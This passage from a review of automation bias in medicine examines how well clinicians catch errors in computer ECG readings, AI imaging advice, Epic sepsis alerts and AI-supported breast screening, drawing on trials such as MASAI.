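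Both studies began with ECGs that the computer had labelled abnormal, and examined the doctors' response only where the label was wrong. So they measure how many false alarms doctors correct (*c* in the earlier formula), but not how many correct readings doctors wrongly overturn (*w*). They also can't show how often the computer missed atrial fibrillation. A Japanese task force's *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram* describes patients with such misses who went untreated for many years because the computer had reported a normal rhythm. In one case, a 71-year-old man at a local check-up had obvious atrial fibrillation that the computer labelled as something milder, and he was told to come back in a year.

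### Pacemakers and other unusual rhythms

The computer is least reliable for patients whose hearts don't beat in the usual way. NewYork-Presbyterian (2005) describes its cardiologists' study of 4,297 consecutive ECGs, in which 13.2% of the computer's rhythm statements needed revision. For the 343 patients with pacemakers, 258 statements (75%) needed revision, compared with 7.8% for everyone else. Patients with pacemakers accounted for about 8% of the recordings but nearly half of the errors. The software often failed to recognise the very small, brief electrical signal that modern pacemakers give off, and the manufacturer was redesigning both hardware and software to fix this.

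Other work from the period found a similar gap between normal and abnormal rhythms. A teaching page from Emergency Medicine Cases, *ecg computer interpretation errors*, cites a computer accuracy of 95% for the normal rhythm and 53.5% for all others, including paced ones. Errors also cluster within the same ECGs. Shah and Rubin (2007), in *Errors in the computerized electrocardiogram interpretation of cardiac rhythm*, found that the computer misread the rhythm in 254 ECGs and made at least one other major error in 137 of them.

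Machines still misread paced rhythms twenty years after the New York study. Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues (2025), in *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, compared a current machine's reports on 526 Polish adults with the judgement of two cardiologists who hadn't seen the reports. About 39% of the reports contained an error, with a higher rate for people aged 60 or over (46%) than for younger people (32%). In one example, the machine reported atrial flutter in an 85-year-old man whose pacemaker was driving both the upper and lower chambers of his heart. The study tested the machine alone, so it doesn't show how many of these errors a treating doctor would have corrected. Kraik and colleagues also describe AI in such software as something for manufacturers to pursue, so their results may have little bearing on newer AI-based readers.

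Children with Wolff-Parkinson-White (WPW) syndrome present a harder problem. They have an extra electrical pathway in the heart, which can cause dangerous rhythms but may produce no symptoms. *Asymptomatic WPW Pattern Detected by School ECG Screening* reports that none of the available computer interpretations named the condition, although specialists had confirmed it. The software suggested heart attacks, poor blood supply or other conduction faults instead. A doctor might well reject a diagnosis of heart attack in a seemingly healthy schoolchild, but to protect the child, the doctor also has to recognise WPW in the tracing. The first reader is often not a specialist.

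### How a computer's reading changes the doctor's

To tell whether the computer causes a doctor's mistake, researchers need to know how similar doctors perform without it. In a randomised trial by Tsai and colleagues, summarised by Lindow and colleagues, internal medicine residents (doctors in specialist training) read two equally difficult sets of ECGs, one with computer interpretations and one without. When the computer was right, its interpretations raised the residents' accuracy from 53% to 68%. When it was wrong, they lowered accuracy from 57% to 48%.

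The computer's wrong readings did some harm, but the residents would have misread 43% of those ECGs anyway. Counting every uncorrected error as automation bias therefore overstates the computer's influence.

These figures allow a rough estimate of who gains from the computer's help. If *e* is the share of computer readings that are wrong, the average change in the residents' accuracy, in percentage points, is

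15(1 − *e*) − 9*e* = 15 − 24*e*.

Accuracy would rise as long as the computer is wrong less than 62.5% of the time. It would rise by about 13 points at the New York error rate for patients without pacemakers (7.8%) and fall by about 3 points at the rate for patients with pacemakers (75%).

The estimate combines two studies and assumes that residents react to a wrong reading of a paced rhythm as they do to any other wrong reading. They may do better, because patients usually know they have a pacemaker and can tell the doctor, which would give her a reason to distrust the printout before she looks at it.

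An experiment with simulated cases by Hillson and colleagues, also summarised by Lindow and colleagues, found that computer readings had a stronger influence on doctors. The readings made primary care doctors more accurate overall and cut their reading time by a quarter. But the computer misread the rhythm on two of the ECGs, and only 24% of the doctors corrected the first error and 10% the second. Doctors may save time partly by checking less, which can do harm when the computer is wrong.

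### Planted errors on mammograms and brain scans

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists some false advice about mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the design. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had simulated. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

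*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment. Nine readers each checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, both with and without AI marks. They gave each scan a suspicion score, with 1 meaning unremarkable. The table combines the two sets of results. The aneurysm columns cover only scans on which the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, with 30 readings at each level of experience.

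| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right advice | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong advice | Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Brain scans rated unremarkable, false AI mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but it fully protected the most senior readers only in the brain scan experiment. Chance could explain some of the difference, because that experiment had only nine readers across three levels of experience. The mammogram readers had also just seen the system get ten cases right in a row, which may have contributed.

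The mammogram figures compare right advice with wrong advice, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done alone. If right advice also raised their scores, as it did for Tsai's residents, the harm from wrong advice is smaller than the drop in the table. The brain-scan figures do include a baseline without AI. Even very experienced readers found something suspicious in more than a third of those readings, so the scans were hard to begin with.

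*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, guidelines for staff who perform ultrasound scans, describes a pathology experiment with similar results. An AI assistant improved the readers' overall performance but led them to follow wrong suggestions on difficult cases. Readers would most welcome a second opinion on such cases, but they are also least able to judge whether it is right.

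### Advice from language models

Image tools usually give a short answer, such as a mark or a category, while a language model can produce a fluent argument for its diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that such arguments could make automation bias more likely, though none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. They worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group received sound advice throughout, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. Average diagnostic scores were about 85% in the first group and 73% in the second.

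Most trials of language models measure whether the advice helps on average when nobody has tampered with it. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 250 physicians at 98 Chinese institutions to write treatment plans for cases in which treatment was hard to choose, for example because lung disease made radiotherapy dangerous. Plans scored 53 out of 100 when physicians worked alone, 61 with reference material from the knowledge base the AI used, and 66 with the AI's help. The AI's own plans for the same cases scored 19 points higher than those of the physicians it had assisted.

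This is encouraging for patients with unusual combinations of illness. But the score measured how fully a written plan met an expert panel's requirements, and no patient was treated according to the plan. Several of the researchers work for the company behind the system. Still, the trial shows that physicians do not use some of the good advice they receive.

Emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen had earlier shown the same tendency. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a randomised trial of software that analysed emergency calls and alerted the dispatcher to a likely cardiac arrest. The software detected more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, and detected them sooner, but the alerts didn't significantly increase the number that dispatchers recognised. The reasons are unknown, though Hildt suggests that poor training, lack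 of trust and frequent false alerts may have contributed.

### Live scanning and the thyroid trial

In most experiments, readers receive finished images, but in ultrasound the clinician makes the image herself and so influences the software's output, which she later has to judge. The trial by Edström and colleagues is valuable because it includes this step. Its 20 participants (eight medical students, three junior doctors and nine senior trainees) scanned the same five thyroid patients. They had ten minutes per patient to scan the nodule, record their own assessment, freeze an image for the S-Detect software and then assess the nodule again.

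The software's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who held the probe, but the groups' results don't support skill as the explanation. Experts scored the senior trainees' scanning at 4.3 out of 5 and the students' at 2.6, yet the software was right 72% of the time on the senior trainees' images and 74% on the students'.

Edström and colleagues think the choice of image probably explains the variation, because the software analyses a single slice, and two slices through the same nodule can produce different results. They cite earlier studies of the breast version of the software, which gave inconsistent diagnoses for 12% to 18% of lesions when operators scanned them in two planes. A clinician could easily check a result by freezing a second slice, and distrust the software if the two results differ. Matching results would be weaker evidence, because the software could make the same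 mistake on both slices.

The software did worst on the trial's only malignant nodule, identifying it in just 15% of scans. That nodule was round and smooth-edged with no calcium deposits, while two of the benign nodules had irregular edges, small calcium deposits and a tall shape, all signs of possible cancer. Because the trial included only one malignant nodule, nobody can tell whether the software does poorly on cancers of this kind or just on this one.

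The count of changed decisions, four for the better and seven for the worse, also needs to be interpreted with caution. Students made seven of the 11 changes, junior doctors three and a senior trainee one. More importantly, the researchers judged the software and the participants on different questions. The software classified nodules as possibly malignant or possibly benign, and the researchers compared its answers with laboratory results. Participants decided whether each nodule needed a biopsy, and their decisions were compared with the view of three experts, who would have biopsied four of the five nodules although only one was cancerous. A participant who dropped a biopsy because the software correctly rated the nodule "possibly benign" could therefore have been counted as making a change for the worse.

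The trial had no planted errors. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, no experiment had yet given sonographers deliberately wrong suggestions during a live scan.

### Do the remedies work?

In the thyroid trial, participants recorded their own view before seeing the output, and they kept their original recommendation in 79 of the 90 analysable cases. They may have been resisting bad advice, but people who stick to their first view will also resist good advice.

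In a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues (2026), 70 physicians diagnosed written cases with a language model. In one arm the model gave its opinion first, and in the other the physician did. The model then summarised where the two agreed and disagreed. Physicians scored about 85% when the model went first and 82% when they went first, a difference that chance could explain. Physicians who used conventional resources scored 75%. The model alone scored about 90%, so deferring to it was usually a good idea. The trial therefore provides little evidence about which order is safer when the model is wrong.

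Recording a first judgement also made it possible to count the 11 changed decisions in the thyroid trial and ask which of them were mistakes. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, recommend keeping such a record in future evaluations. A hospital that kept one could measure whether its own reviewers improve on the device, including for particular groups of patients.

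In a chest X-ray experiment described in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians followed a system's wrong advice even after being told it was unreliable, and experts were susceptible too. This isn't very surprising, because a general warning doesn't show which outputs to doubt. A confidence score for each case could, but, like deferral, it doesn't help when the software is confidently wrong.

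*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) is the clearest test of explanations. In the study, 457 hospital clinicians read written cases with chest X-rays and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They were right 73% of the time without AI. Predictions from an ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when the model also highlighted the parts of the image behind its prediction.

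The researchers also used models with a deliberate, systematic bias, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they saw only the biased predictions and by 9.1 points when the predictions came with highlighted images, a difference that could be due to chance. The highlighting could show that the model was relying on irrelevant parts of the image, but clinicians mostly failed to act on this.

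Explanations may also misdescribe the model. Hildt discusses three networks that classified brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, each with an accuracy above 82%. LIME, a common explanation method, highlighted partly different brain regions for each network. LIME builds a simpler model that imitates the original near one case, so its explanation may not match how the original works. A clinician who finds the highlighted region plausible has therefore learned little about whether the answer is right.

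Some researchers hope that explanations will increase trust, and Hildt reports the suggestion that this might have helped the Copenhagen dispatchers. More trust would help when people ignore correct alerts but do harm when the output is wrong. In the earlier formula, raising trust alone lowers both *c* and *w*. Hildt finds little empirical evidence on the effects of explanations.

Bogun and colleagues called for better education in reading abnormal rhythms. The experiments suggest that knowledge of the images helps, since experienced readers resisted wrong advice better. Training in AI may help less. The doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had plenty of it and still lost 12 points.

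Lindow and colleagues doubt that general practitioners will improve enough, and cite evidence that primary care residents' ECG skills are weak and don't get better over time. They propose instead that skilled doctors re-read the ECG at the specialist service where Swedish patients already go when they start anticoagulants. Five of the 12 wrongly treated patients later received a correct diagnosis, either at follow-up or through this service. Under the proposal, specialists would review ECGs when an error is about to cause harm, and would have far fewer to read than if they checked them all. The proposal wouldn't help anyone whose atrial fibrillation the computer had missed, because those patients never reach the service.

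### From the laboratory to the clinic

Doctors tend to review machine readings less well in experiments with planted errors than in field studies. Hospital doctors corrected the false label for 76% of the patients studied by Bogun and colleagues, and Swedish general practitioners corrected 53%. In Hillson's simulation, at most 24% of doctors corrected each error. The tasks differ too much for a precise comparison, but there are good reasons to expect a gap.

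A doctor in a clinic can talk to the patient, look up an old ECG or ask a colleague, and knows that a mistake could hurt someone, while a participant in an experiment usually has only the material on the screen. Researchers may also choose errors that are harder to spot than most real ones. But participants often know they are being tested, which could make them more careful than they would be at the end of a long shift.

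In the second part of the mammogram experiment, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and a radiologist who worked with such a tool for months would probably learn to distrust it. A real tool that errs much less often could instead lead to the learned carelessness described earlier, but an experiment of 50 images is too short to show this.

Experiments also end once the doctor has read the test. In Sweden, what happened to the patient depended on later steps, including whether the doctor prescribed a drug and whether somebody noticed the mistake at follow-up. Field studies can trace these steps, but they depend on what doctors wrote down and can't show what a doctor would have decided without the computer.

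### Planted errors and atypical patients

None of these experiments planted the same errors in typical and atypical patients and compared how often reviewers caught them. Jabbour and colleagues came closest, because their models were biased against whole groups of patients. Besides the model that diagnosed pneumonia in everyone over 80, they tested one that diagnosed heart failure in anyone with obesity. But both groups are common in hospitals and familiar to any clinician. The experiment also measured the effect of a biased model rather than whether reviewers protect some kinds of patients less well than others.

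The report on the brain-scan experiment illustrates two false marks, both on unusual but harmless anatomy. One was on a funnel-shaped widening at the root of a small artery, and the other was on an artery that splits in two and rejoins. Experienced readers may be better than beginners at recognising such variants, which could explain why false marks misled beginners so much more. But the published results compare readers by experience and don't separate false marks caused by unusual anatomy from other false marks.

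The ECG evidence suggests that whether clinical review protects atypical patients will depend on whether the clinician can tell that a patient is atypical before she reads the output. A pacemaker is usually recorded in the patient's notes, so a clinic could send all these patients' ECGs to a cardiologist without waiting for anyone to spot an error. But if a child has an undiagnosed extra electrical pathway in the heart, the only sign may be the tracing that the computer has misread.

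## Sepsis alerts: review in volume and under time pressure

A general practitioner can wait for a cardiologist's opinion on a doubtful ECG, but hospital staff can't wait long over a possible case of sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites a 4% increase in mortality for each hour of delay in treatment. Sepsis is also easy to miss early, because fever, a fast pulse and low blood pressure have many other causes.

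Many hospitals therefore use software that repeatedly calculates a risk score for each patient from vital signs, laboratory results and other data in the medical record. Models from Epic, a large supplier of electronic records, produce a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When the score passes a threshold, the software alerts a nurse or doctor, who decides whether to order blood cultures, antibiotics or fluids. This is a human-in-the-loop arrangement because the alert does not start treatment by itself.

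In 2024, the FDA authorised a sepsis tool, Sepsis ImmunoScore, as a medical device. It is for patients whose clinician already suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture. Epic's models score patients whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. Hospitals adopted them as part of their record software without FDA authorisation, although FDA guidance from 2022 treats software that warns of time-critical conditions as a device.

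### The first Epic model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. They measured its AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

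Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic and the university's researchers defined the onset of sepsis differently, and Epic had relied on billing codes.

At the threshold Wong and colleagues chose, the model produced alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but caught only 843 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. Most of those 843 patients received timely antibiotics, and clinicians were late in treating only 183 of them.

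Epic disputed the findings, replying that the threshold was too low and would be expected to cause extra false alarms (Healthcare Innovation, *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*). The point about false alarms is fair, but a higher threshold would also have raised the share of cases missed above the 67% already reported. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) later found that the same version had no meaningful sensitivity in two county emergency departments (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*).

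Kamran and colleagues (2024) found another problem when they evaluated the model on the records of 77,000 adult inpatients at Michigan. HealthITAnalytics gives an AUROC of 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. The model did no better than chance when the researchers used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Its inputs included antibiotic orders, so a high score could simply mean that a doctor was already worried. A clinician who treated the score as independent evidence would have been relying partly on her own or a colleague's suspicion.

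### The second version

The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, addressed some of these faults, and hospitals can tune it on their own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals in 95 organisations were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a test of both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems.

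The second version performed better, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. Its AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers excluded every score produced after a clinician had first ordered antibiotics or a relevant test, so its performance did not come only from picking up on clinicians' existing suspicions. But at thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis.

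Staff respond to alerts one at a time, so accuracy per prediction is closer to their experience of false alarms than accuracy per patient. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.86 for the second version when each patient counted once, but 0.62 when every prediction counted separately. The share of positive results that were correct was 14.5% per patient and 4% per prediction.

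### The arithmetic of one shift

Averaged over the 319 days of the 2021 study, about 11 patients in the whole hospital crossed the alert threshold in each 12-hour shift, and about one of them had sepsis. Another two or three patients per shift had sepsis but triggered no alert. Alerts identified only about one patient with late antibiotics every three or four shifts.

If each review takes ten minutes (an assumption, since it could be much shorter or longer), 11 alerts take nearly two hours to review. One nurse assigned to the task could manage that. It becomes difficult when the same patients trigger repeated alerts. Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) gives the study's own workload estimates, which appear here alongside those for the second version.

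| Model and way of counting | Reviews per case found | Time per case at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| First version, one alert per patient | 15 | 2.5 hours |
| First version, every alert, sepsis within 4 hours | 109 | 18 hours |
| Second version, every alert, sepsis within 4 hours | 24–69 | 4–11.5 hours |
| Second version, every alert, sepsis within 12 hours | 21–35 | 3.5–6 hours |
| Second version, every alert, sepsis at any time in the stay | 4–8 | 40–80 minutes |

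The two studies used different thresholds and definitions of sepsis, so the versions can be compared only roughly. Still, the table shows that the workload depends heavily on how soon after an alert sepsis must develop for the alert to count as correct. A hospital that wants to find patients who need antibiotics within hours has to review far more alerts per case than one that wants a list of patients to watch during their stay.

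A nurse who received 109 alerts in a 12-hour shift would have 6.6 minutes for each if they did no other work. At two minutes each, the alerts would take 3.6 hours, but two minutes is barely enough to read the chart, let alone examine the patient. Wong and colleagues (2026) recommend silencing repeat alerts, for example for eight hours after the first. This reduces interruptions but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

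### How staff learn to dismiss alerts

If one alert in 109 is right, and the alerts are independent, a nurse has a 63% chance of reviewing 50 in a row without finding a case of sepsis. She learns that dismissing an alert is nearly always harmless. Even the correct alerts may seem useless to her if the patients are already on antibiotics. Hospitals use the term alert fatigue when staff respond less and less to alerts because so many are false.

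The earlier formula for the error rate after review counts all errors equally, so it makes this behaviour look like good practice. If 88% of alerts are false, as in the 2021 study, a nurse who rejects every alert reduces the error rate from 88% to 12%, but every remaining error is a dismissed case of sepsis. A hospital that measured its reviewers by how often they were right would reward them for ignoring the alerts.

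Poor design can make the problem worse. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* describes a children's intensive care unit where routine respiratory treatments set off about 15% of alerts, and many alerts arrived after staff had already identified severe sepsis. If a nurse didn't complete the follow-up form exactly as designed, the alert kept returning.

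*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hospital at Michigan paused its Epic alerts in April 2020 after nurses said there were too many. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. Staff may have checked on the other patients without clicking on the alerts, but the hospital would then have no record that anyone had reviewed the output.

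Hospitals can raise an alert's threshold to keep their staff's attention, but the alert will then miss more patients. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an emergency department where an earlier alert had produced so many false positives that clinicians disengaged. The department chose a threshold for the replacement that was meant to prevent this, and its sensitivity was 76%, below the intended 80%.

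### Patients whose normal values are abnormal

Lyons and colleagues (2023) used more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals to examine why the first Epic model did better in some hospitals than in others. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several chronic conditions. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. The second version was also weaker at the two large referral centres than at the two systems that included community or safety-net hospitals.

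These comparisons are between hospitals, so they don't prove that the model failed the patients with cancer in particular. But there is good reason to expect trouble with such patients, as the standard definition of sepsis illustrates. It requires a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score, which rates the failure of each of six organ systems from 0 to 4. The kidney score depends on creatinine, a waste product in the blood. A level below 1.2 mg/dL scores 0, 2.0 to 3.4 scores 2, and above 5.0 scores 4.

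Suppose a patient with chronic kidney disease has a usual creatinine of 2.5. A tool that assumes a healthy baseline would give him two points every day and keep raising false alarms. A tool that compares him with his own baseline avoids this, but if infection pushes his creatinine up to 3.4, his score doesn't change. A healthy person whose creatinine rises by a similar amount, from 1.1 to 2.0, gains two points and meets the criterion. For the patient with kidney disease to meet it on creatinine alone, his level would have to exceed 5.0.

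Prediction models use many more measurements than this, but they can have the same weakness if developers train them on labels from this definition, as Epic did with its second version. An evaluation that uses the same definition may then not count a missed case as sepsis.

*Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) shows how much the usual warning signs of sepsis depend on the kind of patient. Within one hospital, 95.1% of the variables studied were statistically significantly associated with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 37.7% were in intensive care. In some departments, creatinine and white blood cell counts didn't separate septic patients from others. Machine learning models maintained their performance across departments better than fixed-rule scores did, so they may reduce this problem but can't remove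 it.

A clinician can check whether a patient's creatinine has really changed by comparing it with their usual level. Meaningful review needs this sort of independent evidence. But the check takes longer than reviewing a previously healthy patient, and people with chronic disease may cause more of the alerts. After several false alarms about the same man's kidneys, a clinician may reasonably start to dismiss the alerts as normal for him, and may dismiss another for the same reason when he does have sepsis.

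In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues found no major differences in the second version's performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity, except those that matched differences in the groups' sepsis rates. This is reassuring, but their fairness audit didn't compare patients with and without chronic disease.

### TREWS and the case for prompt review

The most favourable evidence for alert review comes from TREWS, a system developed at Johns Hopkins University. Its designers tried to account for chronic conditions that resemble sepsis, and the hospital version waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before raising an alert. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that it produced 31,591 alerts in 469,419 encounters (about 7%), with a sensitivity of 82%. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. Staff seem willing to review alerts when more of the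 alerts are correct, although TREWS also differed from Epic's model in how well it fitted into their work.

Adams and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

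Nobody assigned patients at random to prompt or slow review, so we can't conclude that prompt review saved lives. Clinicians probably confirmed the obvious cases sooner, and patients with confusing symptoms may be more likely to die however quickly someone reads the alert. A quiet shift could also lead to both faster confirmation and better care.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 100 patients have obvious sepsis and a 10% risk of death, and 100 have obscure sepsis and a 20% risk. Clinicians promptly confirm 80 of the obvious cases and 40 of the obscure ones, and prompt confirmation doesn't affect survival. Mortality would still be 13.3% in the promptly confirmed group and 17.5% in the other, a gap of 4.2 percentage points. Adjustment would remove this gap only if the records included what made the obscure cases hard to recognize. Atypical patients would be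 over-represented in the slow group, so the study can't separate the harm of slow review from the danger of being hard to diagnose.

Randomised trials avoid this problem by comparing patients or wards with and without alerts. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, describes a single-centre trial in Thailand in which 68% of emergency patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour when a machine learning alert was used, compared with about 60% under usual care. Arabi and colleagues (2024) introduced a simple rule-based alert to 45 hospital wards in Saudi Arabia in random order. After adjustment, in-hospital mortality at 90 days was about 15% lower in relative terms with the alert.

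These trials are better evidence than the TREWS study that alerts can help. But they tested the alert and the staff's response together, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from careful review, or whether it extended to patients with chronic disease.

### The patient without an alert

Staff can review only the alerts that appear, and in the 2021 study none appeared for 1,709 patients with sepsis. The second version of the model would miss 40% of cases at the thresholds in the 2026 study, and that figure excludes patients who had no usable score. The model isn't reliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, and at Michigan 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria before it could give a reliable score. If these patients are included, the model would have flagged only about 42% of all cases there. Some of the patients it would have missed were probably so ill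 on arrival that staff didn't need an alert to notice.

Even these figures may understate the problem. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. If the software raised no alert and no clinician suspected an infection, the study would not count the patient as a missed case. Atypical patients could easily go uncounted in this way, because both the software and the staff can miss sepsis when the symptoms are unusual.

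A hospital could look for missed cases by reviewing patients who had no alert. With the first Epic model, about one in 18 of these patients had sepsis, close to the study's estimate of one case per 15 patients reviewed after a single alert. With the second version, between about one in 33 and one in 100 had sepsis. When the software misses fewer cases, staff have to review more patients without alerts to find each one.

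## Breast screening: letting the algorithm decide how much human reading a scan gets

When sepsis software misses a patient, it gives staff no alert to review. In European breast screening, by contrast, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). The dispute is over how much of this reading an algorithm can safely remove, and for which women.

In Germany, two radiologists read each scan independently, while in southern Sweden the second sees the first one's assessment. Difficult cases go to a consensus meeting, and the programme recalls a woman for further tests if the suspicion remains. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis which found that double reading catches 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one extra cancer for about every 2,300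 second readings. Many countries are short of the breast radiologists needed for these readings.

Double reading still misses cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the German programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016. Interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, tend to have a worse prognosis. According to Lång and colleagues, 20% to 30% of them show highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram when someone looks back at it.

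The alternative is to use an AI risk score to set how many people read each scan. High-scoring scans still get two readers, and the rest get one or, in some proposals, none. The Capital Region of Denmark has used AI to choose between single and double reading since November 2021, according to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*.

### The MASAI trial

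The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI-supported group, the Transpara software scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

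Readers could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, which readers were supposed to display only after looking at the scan themselves. They were told to recall women with scores in roughly the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the results from two years of follow-up, shown in the last three rows of the table.

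| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| False alarms among recalls | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
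| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings and only seven more false alarms. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The radiologists also used their own judgement, recalling only 38.9% of the women in the extra-high-risk group despite the instruction.

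In MASAI, scans in the AI group had fewer readings, but their readers also had risk scores and, for the higher scores, marks on the image. The marks could have helped readers find enough additional cancers to hide a small loss from removing the second reader. The trial therefore supports using these changes together, but doesn't show that a single reading of a low-scoring scan is as good as two.

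Hernström and colleagues showed readers the score to create a "beneficial bias". The aim was to make radiologists less inclined to recall women with low scores and more inclined to recall those with high scores. This deliberate use of automation bias should help when the score is right. But if a woman has cancer and her scan scores 3, one radiologist reads it instead of two, after seeing a score that suggests it is probably normal.

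### What the interval cancers show

The trial mainly aimed to show that AI-supported screening would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit was just below the threshold of 1.20, so the trial narrowly met its aim. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the result as a 12% reduction, but chance could easily explain a difference of 11 cancers.

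The improvement in sensitivity is statistically firmer but harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, which was 338 out of 420 in the AI group and 262 out of 355 in the control group. The AI group therefore had 65 more cancers in total, although randomisation should have made the numbers similar. Some of the difference may be chance. The rest would be tumours that double reading would not have found until the next round or later, or that would never have caused harm.

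Finding any of these tumours raises measured sensitivity. If AI-supported screening had only caught the 11 cancers that would otherwise have appeared between rounds, sensitivity would have risen from 73.8% to 76.9%, less than half the reported gain. Finding the next round's cancers early is a good reason to screen, and Hernström and colleagues saw no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless. But we need results from later screening rounds to know how much the earlier detection helped.

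### Why the German study supports weaker conclusions

PRAIM included 461,818 women, over four times as many as MASAI, and involved 119 radiologists at 12 screening sites. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, a difference of 17.6%. The recall rate was 2.5% lower with AI, which could be due to chance.

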